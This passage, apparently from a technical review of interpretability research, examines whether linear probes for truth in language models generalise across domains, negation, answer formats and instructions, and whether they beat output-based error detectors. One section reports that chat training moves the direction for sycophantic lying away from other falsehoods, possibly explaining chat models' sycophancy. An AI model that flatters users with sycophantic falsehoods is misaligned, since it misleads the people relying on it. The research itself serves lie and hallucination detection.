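|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both measures level off as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. This is why the original study found an $R^2$ of 0.98 between the weighted cosine and transfer. By the same formulas, the AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about −0.38.

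In the follow-up study, Ying and colleagues found $R^2$ values between 0.94 and 0.99 across several models and layers. The pattern also held for probes that classify gender or the topic of a text, so the result is more about linear probes than about truth. The fit was worse for difference-in-means probes, at 0.79. The method also needs labelled data from the new dataset, so people can't use it to predict that a probe will fail on text they have no labels for.

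A better measure of similarity weakens the part of Azizian and colleagues' argument that relies on low ordinary cosines, but their probes failed to transfer regardless of how similarity is measured.

### Removing directions one at a time

Joint training can find a general direction, but it can't show that specific directions exist alongside it. Ying and colleagues developed a procedure called Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection) to do that.

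1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction $v$ to length 1.
2. Remove that direction by replacing every activation $x$ with $x - (v\cdot x)\,v$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat to get further general directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones.
4. Do the same with groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
5. Train probes on single domains, using whatever is left.

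The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The next four also worked across domains. Each direction from the last step was accurate on its own domain but mostly close to guessing on the others.

Finding five general directions does not prove that there are five separate features. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid noise, so removing that direction can leave behind part of the difference between activations for true and false statements, and the next probe can use what remains.

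A more serious doubt is that the specific directions may reflect confounds, since a confound would also produce a direction that works on only one dataset. Gemini-3-Pro generated most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues accept that this may have introduced misleading features. In their steering experiment, several specific directions improved a model's answers, which suggests that at least some are not just artifacts of the data.

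To look for directions between the two extremes, they used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). It changes the activations as little as possible while making the average activation for true statements equal to the average for false ones, so a linear probe can no longer separate the two. They erased truth for one type at a time and retrained the probes on every dataset.

Erasing the truth direction for definitions reduced only the definition probes to about 0.5. New probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so the model must have more than one truth direction. The probes had also transferred well between types before the erasure, so at least some types must share a direction. After the erasure, they still transferred to some types but failed on others, depending on the type erased and the type used for training.

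Ying and colleagues then calculated which set of shared directions would best explain all these scores. The calculation gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. It assumes that the amount by which a probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 is the sum of contributions from separate directions, which is a considerable simplification. The erasure results are good evidence of partial sharing even without this assumption, but the exact groups are less certain.

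### How chat training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they came from. They trained probes on the factual, logical and fictional types and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 for the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 for the chat version of Llama-8B. The chat score for Llama-70B is higher than the 0.55 in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small.

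The directions for sycophancy and the other types were also more alike in the base models. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the direction for sycophantic lying away from those for other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They didn't test whether changing the arrangement of these directions changes how often a model gives in to the user. The shift also depends somewhat on the method, since in two Qwen models it appeared only with the stronger regularisation. Even the base models scored below 0.75, so a detector for sycophantic lies would need examples of them in its training data.

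## Whether negation shows a second truth dimension or an early stage of processing

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, and researchers disagree about why. Bürger and colleagues treat the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, as part of how language models represent truth, alongside the general direction, $t_G$. Poulis and colleagues argue that $t_P$ dominates only until the model has taken "not" into account, and then fades. If they are right, whether a second dimension appears depends largely on which layer researchers examine.

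### The directions rotate from layer to layer

Marks and Tegmark had already seen a sign of this in Llama-2-13B when they plotted statements about cities and their negations at several layers. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles deeper in the model and aligned in still later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model computes how closely the terms in a statement are associated before it computes whether the statement is true.

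The two-dimensional model can describe all three stages. The truth direction is $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two directions is

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

This is close to −1 when $t_P$ is much longer, 0 when the two are equally long, and close to +1 when $t_G$ is much longer. The rotation therefore requires only a change in their relative lengths.

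Poulis and colleagues measured that change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer they trained a logistic regression probe on 1,116 plain statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds.

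The early probes' AUROC near 0 means that they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. This would happen if they responded to whether the sentence would be true without "not". A probe that detected only "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. The truth of the un-negated claim is therefore a more exact description of what the early probes capture than Poulis and colleagues' statement that they primarily capture polarity.

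They also calculated what fraction of the truth-related variance in activations each direction explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explains about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explains more than $t_P$, whose share has fallen. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. That is a sensible rule, but in this model it selected the layer where the two directions were equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

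The timing supports them, but it doesn't show that the model computes $t_G$ from $t_P$. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the share of $t_P$ can fall just because $t_G$ has grown. A more direct test would be to delete $t_P$ at layer 7 and check whether later layers still separate true negated statements from false ones. The deletion should weaken that separation if the model builds $t_G$ from $t_P$, whereas $t_G$ should survive if the model computes the two separately. Poulis and colleagues did not intervene on the model in this way.

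### How a model combines "not" with the rest of the sentence

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) intervened on how models process "not" rather than on truth directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared each model's preference for a correct answer with its preference for one that would be correct without "not".

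By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at the end of a phrase whether "not" came before it. The model used this information in later layers. To find out which ones, Zhou and colleagues let the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and the first token, in a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14.

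They also looked at which words the attention output in these layers made more likely, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one of the ten most promoted words at some layer from 10 to 18 was related to the negated phrase as a whole. They found direct suppression of the concept after "not" in more than 30%. The model therefore seems mainly to construct a meaning for "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, to suppress words related to gas.

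This fits the order that Poulis and colleagues found. "Not" is available early, while probes still classify negated statements backwards. The combined meaning reaches the last token around layer 14, between the layer where $t_P$ and $t_G$ are equal and the layer where $t_G$ is ahead. The match in layer numbers may be partly coincidence, because one study used unfinished prompts and the other used complete statements. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) adds some support by tracing negation mainly to layers four to six of GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers.

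But the un-negated version of a sentence can still influence the model's answer after it processes "not". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on 95.2% of plain prompts and 50.5% of negated ones. Adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, so the model wasn't ignoring the word. Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 17 was promoting answers that fit the sentence without "not". When they restricted the last token's attention from a well-chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

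Information about the un-negated phrase can thus still affect the output after the model has computed the negated meaning. This is some indirect evidence that $t_P$ is more than a leftover from early processing. It is indirect because Zhou and colleagues didn't measure $t_P$, and the later attention could be drawing on earlier tokens for the information.

### Whether the model or the layer causes the failure

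Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, explain the failure on negation differently, arguing that it depends more on the language model's capability than on the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They used logistic regression, the difference in means, a support vector machine (another way of fitting a flat boundary) and a small neural network, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

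| Model | Layer, base model | Layer, chat version | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 13 | 0 of 6 in both |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 13 | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 13 | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 33 | 5 of 6 in the base model, 6 of 6 in the chat version |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which supports Bao and colleagues' claim that probe design matters little in more capable models. Bao and colleagues left out Bürger and colleagues' TTPD classifier partly because they expected it to have no special advantage once the affirmative and general truth directions line up. In several of their tests, its outputs also resembled those of the difference-in-means probe.

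The evidence for capability is weaker than it looks in the table. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect 1. Bao and colleagues also tested only one layer per model, using the same selection rule as Bürger and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B, that meant layers 12 and 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found $t_P$ and $t_G$ equally strong. At those layers, small differences between topics can push the AUROC above or below 0.5, so four out of six is a score one might expect from a model partway through the transition.

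The results for Llama-2-13B also fit the early-stage reading. Marks and Tegmark found the two truth directions roughly perpendicular at layer 12. At layer 13, Bao and colleagues found successful transfer on four topics. At layer 15, Marks and Tegmark's city probe classified most negated statements correctly. The topics and measures differ, but moving a few layers within one model seems to matter about as much as switching models.

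The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models complete the transition earlier or more thoroughly. Poulis and colleagues report strong transfer among simple city statements, including negated ones, in all four of their models, the smallest of which has 2.1 billion parameters. But Marks and Tegmark's city probe did worse on negated statements in Llama-2-70B than in the 13B model, and fine-tuning alone changed the outcome in OLMo 2 and Apertus. To separate these influences, researchers would have to compare models across all their layers.

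Bao and colleagues take the complete failure in Llama-2-7B as a sign that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. That doesn't follow, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail even when the model has a clear general direction. Researchers have to include negated statements in the search to find out whether that direction exists.

### Searching for the directions without labels

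Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, did this for Llama-2-7B at layer 16. They reformulated contrast-consistent search so that a direct calculation replaces the training of a probe. Suppose $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are the activations for a pair of contrasting statements, after subtracting the average. A direction $v$ of length 1 then gets the score

$$-2\sum (v\cdot x^{+})(v\cdot x^{-})$$

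summed over all pairs. The score is high when the two statements in each pair lie far from the average on opposite sides. The calculation returns a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that has the highest score.

For each city, Schouten and Bloem wrote one statement with the correct country and one with an incorrect country, each with and without "not". They used all six pairs of these four statements. The first direction separated true statements from false ones regardless of negation. The second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, which makes it a version of $t_P$. The third separated affirmative from negated statements.

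Schouten and Bloem present this as a replication of the finding that truth and polarity share a subspace. Some of the result follows from the method, which always returns perpendicular directions. Four statements can also differ from their average in at most three dimensions, so no more than three directions could show a consistent contrast within every city. But the method did not guarantee that each direction would match a recognisable property, or that truth would come first. Llama-2-7B therefore has a direction for truth that works across negation, at least for cities, only a few layers after the layer where Bao and colleagues' probes failed. However, $t_P$ was still the second-strongest contrast halfway through the network.

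Vicidomini found the opposite order in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same four kinds of statement at layer 14 of 28. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts, so this small model also represents truth in a way that holds for negated statements. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so by the formula above, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

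Vicidomini pooled the differences between true and false statements at layer 15 across affirmative and negated pairs, and calculated their main direction without using polarity labels. This direction was almost the same as $t_P$ (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with $t_G$ (cosine 0.157). Anyone who used this method to look for truth in mixed text in this model would find a direction that does not account for "not".

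Vicidomini chose layer 14 because the direction worked well there on affirmative statements. This choice may favour $t_P$, which helps separate true from false affirmative statements and is a hindrance only on negated ones. The test covers a single layer, so it can't show whether $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$ in a later layer of this model.

### Beyond a single "not"

For simple sentences with one "not", it is fairly well established that early layers can separate statements by whether the un-negated claim is true, and that a direction that works for both polarities exists even in some small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change across layers favours the view that the two equally strong dimensions are a stage of processing. It is less clear whether the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ disappears in every model, or whether it affects the output while it is present.

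An early stage of processing also can't explain every failure on negation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even in the last layers of their model, long after the transition should have ended.

Other forms of negation remain largely untested. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", and list "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" among the forms not yet covered. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) included expressions such as "hardly" and "fails to", and words such as "impossible", in a test of how well models handle false or unsupported text. Accuracy still fell overall, by amounts that varied with the model and the task. But the test measured the models' answers, not truth directions. Bürger and colleagues leave a related problem for future work, how to tell reliably from the activations whether a model treats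 a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

Sentences such as "Beijing lies outside China" would be a useful test because they deny a familiar association without the word "not". If early layers mainly register the association between Beijing and China, a probe trained on plain city statements should wrongly score this sentence as true.

Double negation could also show more exactly what $t_P$ represents. It may follow the truth of the underlying claim, or it may combine the truth of the whole sentence with the presence of "not". These two descriptions give the same predictions for sentences with a single "not", but different ones for "It is not the case that Beijing is not in China". The underlying claim, that Beijing is in China, is true, so if $t_P$ follows that claim, an early-layer probe should correctly classify the sentence as true. If $t_P$ depends on the truth of the whole sentence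 and the presence of "not", the probe should classify it as false, as it does with true sentences that contain a single "not".

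## Whether failed transfer means that no shared direction exists

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can misclassify every negated one, even when the model has a direction that works for both. Narrow training data may also explain failures to transfer between subjects and tasks. If a geography probe does badly on arithmetic, the model may lack a direction that covers both, or it may have one that training on geography alone did not find. Researchers often try to settle this by training one probe on all the subjects and tasks together, but success there is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems.

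### A joint probe can work without a shared feature

Suppose a model has four perpendicular truth directions, one for each subject, and each activation is a list of four numbers. For a geography statement, the first number is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the rest are zero. Arithmetic uses the second number, medicine the third and law the fourth. The table gives each probe's score for a true statement. A false statement gets the same score with the sign reversed.

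| Training data | Direction | Geography | Arithmetic | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each single-subject probe gives true and false statements from other subjects the same score, so its AUROC on those subjects is 0.5. The joint probe separates true from false statements perfectly on all three subjects, although the model has no general truth feature. It performs at chance on law, which was not in its training data.

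The joint probe doesn't require the subjects' truth directions to be perpendicular. If the directions are $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the probe needs a $w$ for which every $w \cdot d_k$ is positive. Such a $w$ exists whenever none of the directions is a linear combination of the others, because the equations $w \cdot d_k = 1$ then have a solution. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so up to 4,096 directions can meet this condition.

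The joint probe is more sensitive to noise. If every number also varies at random with a spread of 0.25, the probe's AUROC on the training subjects is above 0.99 for three subjects and about 0.96 for ten. Azizian and colleagues found a small loss of this kind when they replaced seven separate probes with one.

In a toy example, five numbers represent each statement. Four of them each track truth in one subject, and the fifth is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every subject. To make this shared feature hard to find, each subject's own number is three times as strong, at ±3, and the numbers that belong to other subjects vary at random with a spread of 1. A difference-in-means probe trained on geography, the first subject, has the direction (3, 0, 0, 0, 1). On law, the shared feature moves the probe's score by only ±1, while the geography number adds noise with a spread of 3.

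Training on $n$ subjects averages their directions. The weight on each subject's own number shrinks to $3/n$, the shared weight stays at 1, and the noise on a new subject falls to $3/\sqrt{n}$. The gap between true and false scores, divided by that noise, is then

$$s = \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{3}$$

which the formula $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ converts into an AUROC.

| Subjects in training | New subject, no shared feature | New subject, shared feature |
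|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

A joint probe can do well on its training subjects whether or not a shared direction exists, so researchers have to test it on held-out subjects. They should also check whether its score on the held-out subjects rises as they add training subjects. Liu and colleagues found such a rise on unseen tasks, although accuracy reached only about 70%.

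The same model shows why a disappointing held-out score is weak evidence for separate directions. With six training subjects, the joint probe would score 0.88 on a seventh, while a probe trained on the seventh would be perfect. Azizian and colleagues found a similar gap between their six-task probes and probes trained on the seventh task. A shared feature that is weaker than the task-specific ones could also produce this gap.

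### What else a held-out test needs

A transferred probe may fail because the model does not represent which of the new statements are true. To rule this out, researchers need to train a second probe on the new data. If that probe also fails, the model's activations had no linear truth signal to detect, and the failed transfer is only weak evidence about whether a shared direction exists.

Successful transfer can also mislead when the old and new datasets share a confound. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), correctness labels produced by a rule of thumb can create a probe signal that survives transfer controls. For example, if a rule wrongly marks every unusually worded answer as incorrect in every dataset, a probe that detects unusual wording will seem to generalise.

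### Statements that combine or count facts

The clearest tests use statements written by researchers, because nobody has to judge what the model meant. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements pooled from six topics, then tested them on pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe ranked true combinations above false ones more often than chance. They did worse on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical elements and translations.

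The facts in these combinations also appeared in the training data, so the test covered a new sentence form but no new facts. Scoring above chance is also an easy standard to meet. If each half of an "and" statement is true with probability 0.71, as in Marks and Tegmark's data, a probe that used only the truth of the second half would get an AUROC of about 0.79.

Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes weren't creating the direction. They replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones and trained the probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that the separation comes from the model's training, though the check can't rule out a confound learned in training.

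Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder while keeping the same city facts, so missing knowledge can't explain their results. Some of their statements claim that exactly two of the listed cities are in a given country. When the list has only two cities, this is an "and" statement that both are in the country, and a probe trained on such lists classifies new ones almost perfectly. With three cities, the AUROC of a probe trained on that same task drops to roughly 0.8. It drops very little further with four or five, so the difficulty seems to come from counting and not just from longer sentences.

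In the study by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on two-city lists missed most of the signal that a probe trained on five-city lists found in five-city lists. This is the strongest evidence in the study for a separate direction. But the five-city probe may depend on some cue specific to long lists, and every probe in the study was trained on a single task. In the example above, training on a single subject gives weak transfer even when a shared feature exists. Poulis and colleagues could test whether that happened here by training a probe on several counting and retrieval tasks together and testing it on a task left out of training.

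The failures on longer sums are harder to interpret. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt included a question about whether the sum was correct. The model may not have computed the answers, or it may have represented them in a way that a linear probe can't detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could solve the sums.

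They also found a case in which weak transfer didn't mean that no common direction was available. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to simple city statements when the model read the statements alone. With the same model and statements, but a prompt that began with "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", a probe trained on the same sums scored 0.96 on the city statements.

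The direction that sums and city statements share may not represent truth itself. At the end of a question, the model is about to output its answer, and Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the end of a prompt encode the next word. Poulis and colleagues took these scores from layer 25 of 32, which is late enough that the shared signal could be an upcoming "yes". Transfer to counting stayed poor with every wording they tried. In the two Gemma models, asking the question mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts.

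### From statements to answers

Judging a model's answers adds complications, because the answers vary in length and style and someone must decide which are correct. Bao and colleagues applied their statement probes to two sets of questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, they had Llama-3.1-8B write 20 answers to each question, so only this test uses the model's own answers.

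The statement probes worked on both, and generally improved when the prompt included solved examples. On MMLU they mostly had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it appears, because the MMLU probes were trained on only 3,990 examples (70% of 5,700 question–answer pairs), few enough for a linear probe with 4,096 weights to fit chance patterns in the training set.

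On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe is useful as a filter but can't reliably detect wrong answers, and Bao and colleagues don't report how well filtering by the model's own confidence would have worked.

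The probes also succeeded on summaries, but the accurate and inaccurate summaries came from different datasets, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting where a summary came from.

### Detectors that learned the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that such a shortcut accounted for most of the apparent success in its tests. The tests used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions about a passage, summarise it, or turn structured data into text. A response counts as a hallucination if it includes claims that the supplied material doesn't support, whether or not those claims are true.

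The structured-data task produces hallucinations far more often than the other two. In the test set, the rates for Llama-2-7B were about 82% for structured data, 35% for questions and 34% for summaries, judging by the precision of detectors that flag every response. Dubanowska and colleagues built a deliberately naive classifier that flags every structured-data response and nothing else. With equal numbers of each task, it catches 54% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 12% of the sound responses, which gives an AUROC of

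$$\frac{0.54 + (1 - 0.12)}{2} = 0.71$$

That is close to the scores of real detectors. The table includes ReDeEP, which had the best published results on RAGTruth and combines measures of the model's attention and of the changes its MLPs make. The last column gives scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, after training or tuning on RAGTruth.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
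| Naive, by task | 0.71 | – |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The structured-data prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on the last layer identified them perfectly. Any detector that uses activations can therefore easily learn to recognize the task instead of the hallucination.

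Within single tasks, where this shortcut doesn't help, logistic regression still scored between 0.64 and 0.69, so it also uses some other signal. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained it on one RAGTruth task and tested it on the others, using the layer that had worked best for all tasks together. It scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, and 0.45 to 0.56 on the others. Because it scored so low even on its own task, this test can't distinguish separate directions from a weak shared one. The failures on SQuAD are good evidence against using these detectors on new data, but they mainly show that detectors trained on an unbalanced mixture learn the imbalance, not whether a shared direction exists.

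### Labels that make the answer uninformative

Bhandari and colleagues give three possible reasons for failed transfer: confounds in the labels, probes that are too simple, and the lack of any transferable signal in the model. Their balanced labels address the first, because the probe has to detect whether an added "True" or "False" is correct, which an answer's length or style can't predict by itself.

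For each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, they sampled 32 answers from each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things. The linear probe in the table is the difference in means corrected by the inverse covariance, which was the strongest linear method on TriviaQA.

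| Model | Test data | Neural network, balanced labels | Neural network, ordinary labels | Linear, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
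| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

In Gemma and Llama, ordinary labels give better scores on TriviaQA, where the confounds still hold, and worse scores on the new datasets, as one would expect if ordinary labels let a probe learn confounds. In Qwen, the network with ordinary labels was already worse on TriviaQA, so its weakness on the new datasets may have nothing to do with confounds. The two kinds of network also read different tokens: one reads the added word and the other reads the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference.

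They conclude from their results that a transferable signal exists. The evidence supports this for factual questions, but that is a narrow range, and Azizian and colleagues had also found good transfer between sets of general-knowledge questions. Even within that range, the signal depends on how the researchers elicit it. When they tested the balanced-label networks on TriviaQA answers with no word added, the AUROC was 0.70 in Gemma but not significantly above chance in Llama or Qwen.

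PopQA also has a labelling problem. Models often ask for clarification of its ambiguous questions, and the automatic matching marks these replies as incorrect. A probe that detects requests for clarification would therefore appear to detect errors.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the signal needs by keeping only the directions along which Gemma's activations vary most. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the network kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. They infer that transfer to obscure facts relies on higher-dimensional structure. The signal for these facts could instead lie along a few directions that vary little overall, since this procedure discards those directions first.

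### Repairing a probe that has failed to transfer

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show most directly that a probe that fails to transfer can still contain a direction that does. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Jang and colleagues trained a difference-in-means probe on the final-layer activation just before the verdict, with the models instructed to answer "Yes" or "No". They then changed the instruction, for example by asking whether the answer was *incorrect*.

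The probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. To repair it, they compared activations for the same answer under different instructions. Whether the answer is correct doesn't change within such a pair, so the differences mostly reflect how the model has to express its verdict. They found the few directions along which these differences vary most, typically about eight, and put them in a matrix $E$. Removing those directions from the probe $w$ gives

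$$w' = (I - EE^{T})\,w$$

Suppose a model represents each answer with two numbers. Correct answers lie at (1, 2) under the ordinary question and (1, −2) under the negated one, and incorrect answers lie at the opposite points. A probe trained on the ordinary question has the direction (1, 2), so under the negated question it gives correct answers a score of 1 − 4 = −3. Subtracting each answer's position under the negated question from its position under the ordinary one gives (0, 4) for correct answers and (0, −4) for incorrect ones. These differences lie entirely along the second number, and finding that direction doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Removing it from the probe leaves (1, 0), which works under both questions.

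Jang and colleagues didn't use any of the instructions below to find the directions they removed. The figures are average AUROCs over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

| Instruction | Original probe | Repaired probe | Probe trained on this instruction | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Answer "No" if it is correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
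| Answer "False" if it is correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Answer "0" if it is correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The repaired probe performs almost as well as probes trained with labels for each instruction. Removing the same number of random directions does not help. Finding the directions to remove requires no labels, but training the original probe still requires labels for which answers were correct. A probe trained with labels under two response formats does about as well as the repaired probe, so the advantage of the repair is that it needs fewer labels.

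Transfer also depends on the layer. Halfway through the models, the original method works almost equally well for the ordinary question, the negated question and the "No means correct" instruction, with AUROCs of about 0.78. The scores diverge only in later layers. A researcher who tested only the final layer could easily conclude that each instruction has its own direction for correctness.

These tests show that a correctness direction can transfer from one instruction to another. Because they don't change the subject, they don't show whether science and mathematics share a correctness direction.

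### Whether the activations add anything to the output

Even a direction that transfers may give users no information beyond the model's output. The drops that Jang and colleagues report imply that the model's own verdict has an AUROC of about 0.79 under the ordinary question, only slightly below the probe's. The probe's advantage is much larger when an awkward instruction makes the verdict unreliable.

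*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested how much activations add to a strong detector that uses only the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where an answer was correct if the identifier in it existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. But for Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors on this task with an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. All four gains were statistically reliable.

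Armstrong and colleagues found a larger advantage over a weaker baseline. On science questions with ready-made answers, their direction had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability that the model assigned to each answer. When they used the same direction to choose among five model-written answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% accuracy of the model's default answers. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short exam answers and free text, but they did not train a direction on free text to test this explanation.

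The baseline matters even more when models write their own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the activations. To remove clues in the text, the researchers built a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. A classifier given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.50. On long paths, both the probe (0.58) and the model's output (0.54) were close to guessing. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59, so in this case the activations carried information missing from the output.

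## Whether probes follow truth or likelihood, plausibility and obedience to instructions

Language models learn by predicting text, and people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Egypt". A model therefore tends to give true sentences a higher probability, and a probe trained on sentences like these may detect likely text instead of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style and topic as other features that correlate with truth in natural text. In chat models, truth also correlates with obedience, because developers train these models to answer honestly. Researchers can distinguish truth from these features only with text where they differ, such as a sentence that is likely but false.

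### Likely but false sentences

Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets include sentences whose most likely ending makes them false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark calculated how strongly the truth of the statements correlates with the log probability that the model assigns to them.

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | AUROC of ranking by probability (estimate) |
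|---|---|---|
| Cities | +0.85 | 0.99 |
| Translations | +0.95 | almost 1 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

The last column estimates how well someone could separate true from false by probability alone. If log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width among true and false statements, a correlation of $r$ gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

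Probability would thus sort the affirmative statements almost perfectly and get nearly all the negated translations backwards.

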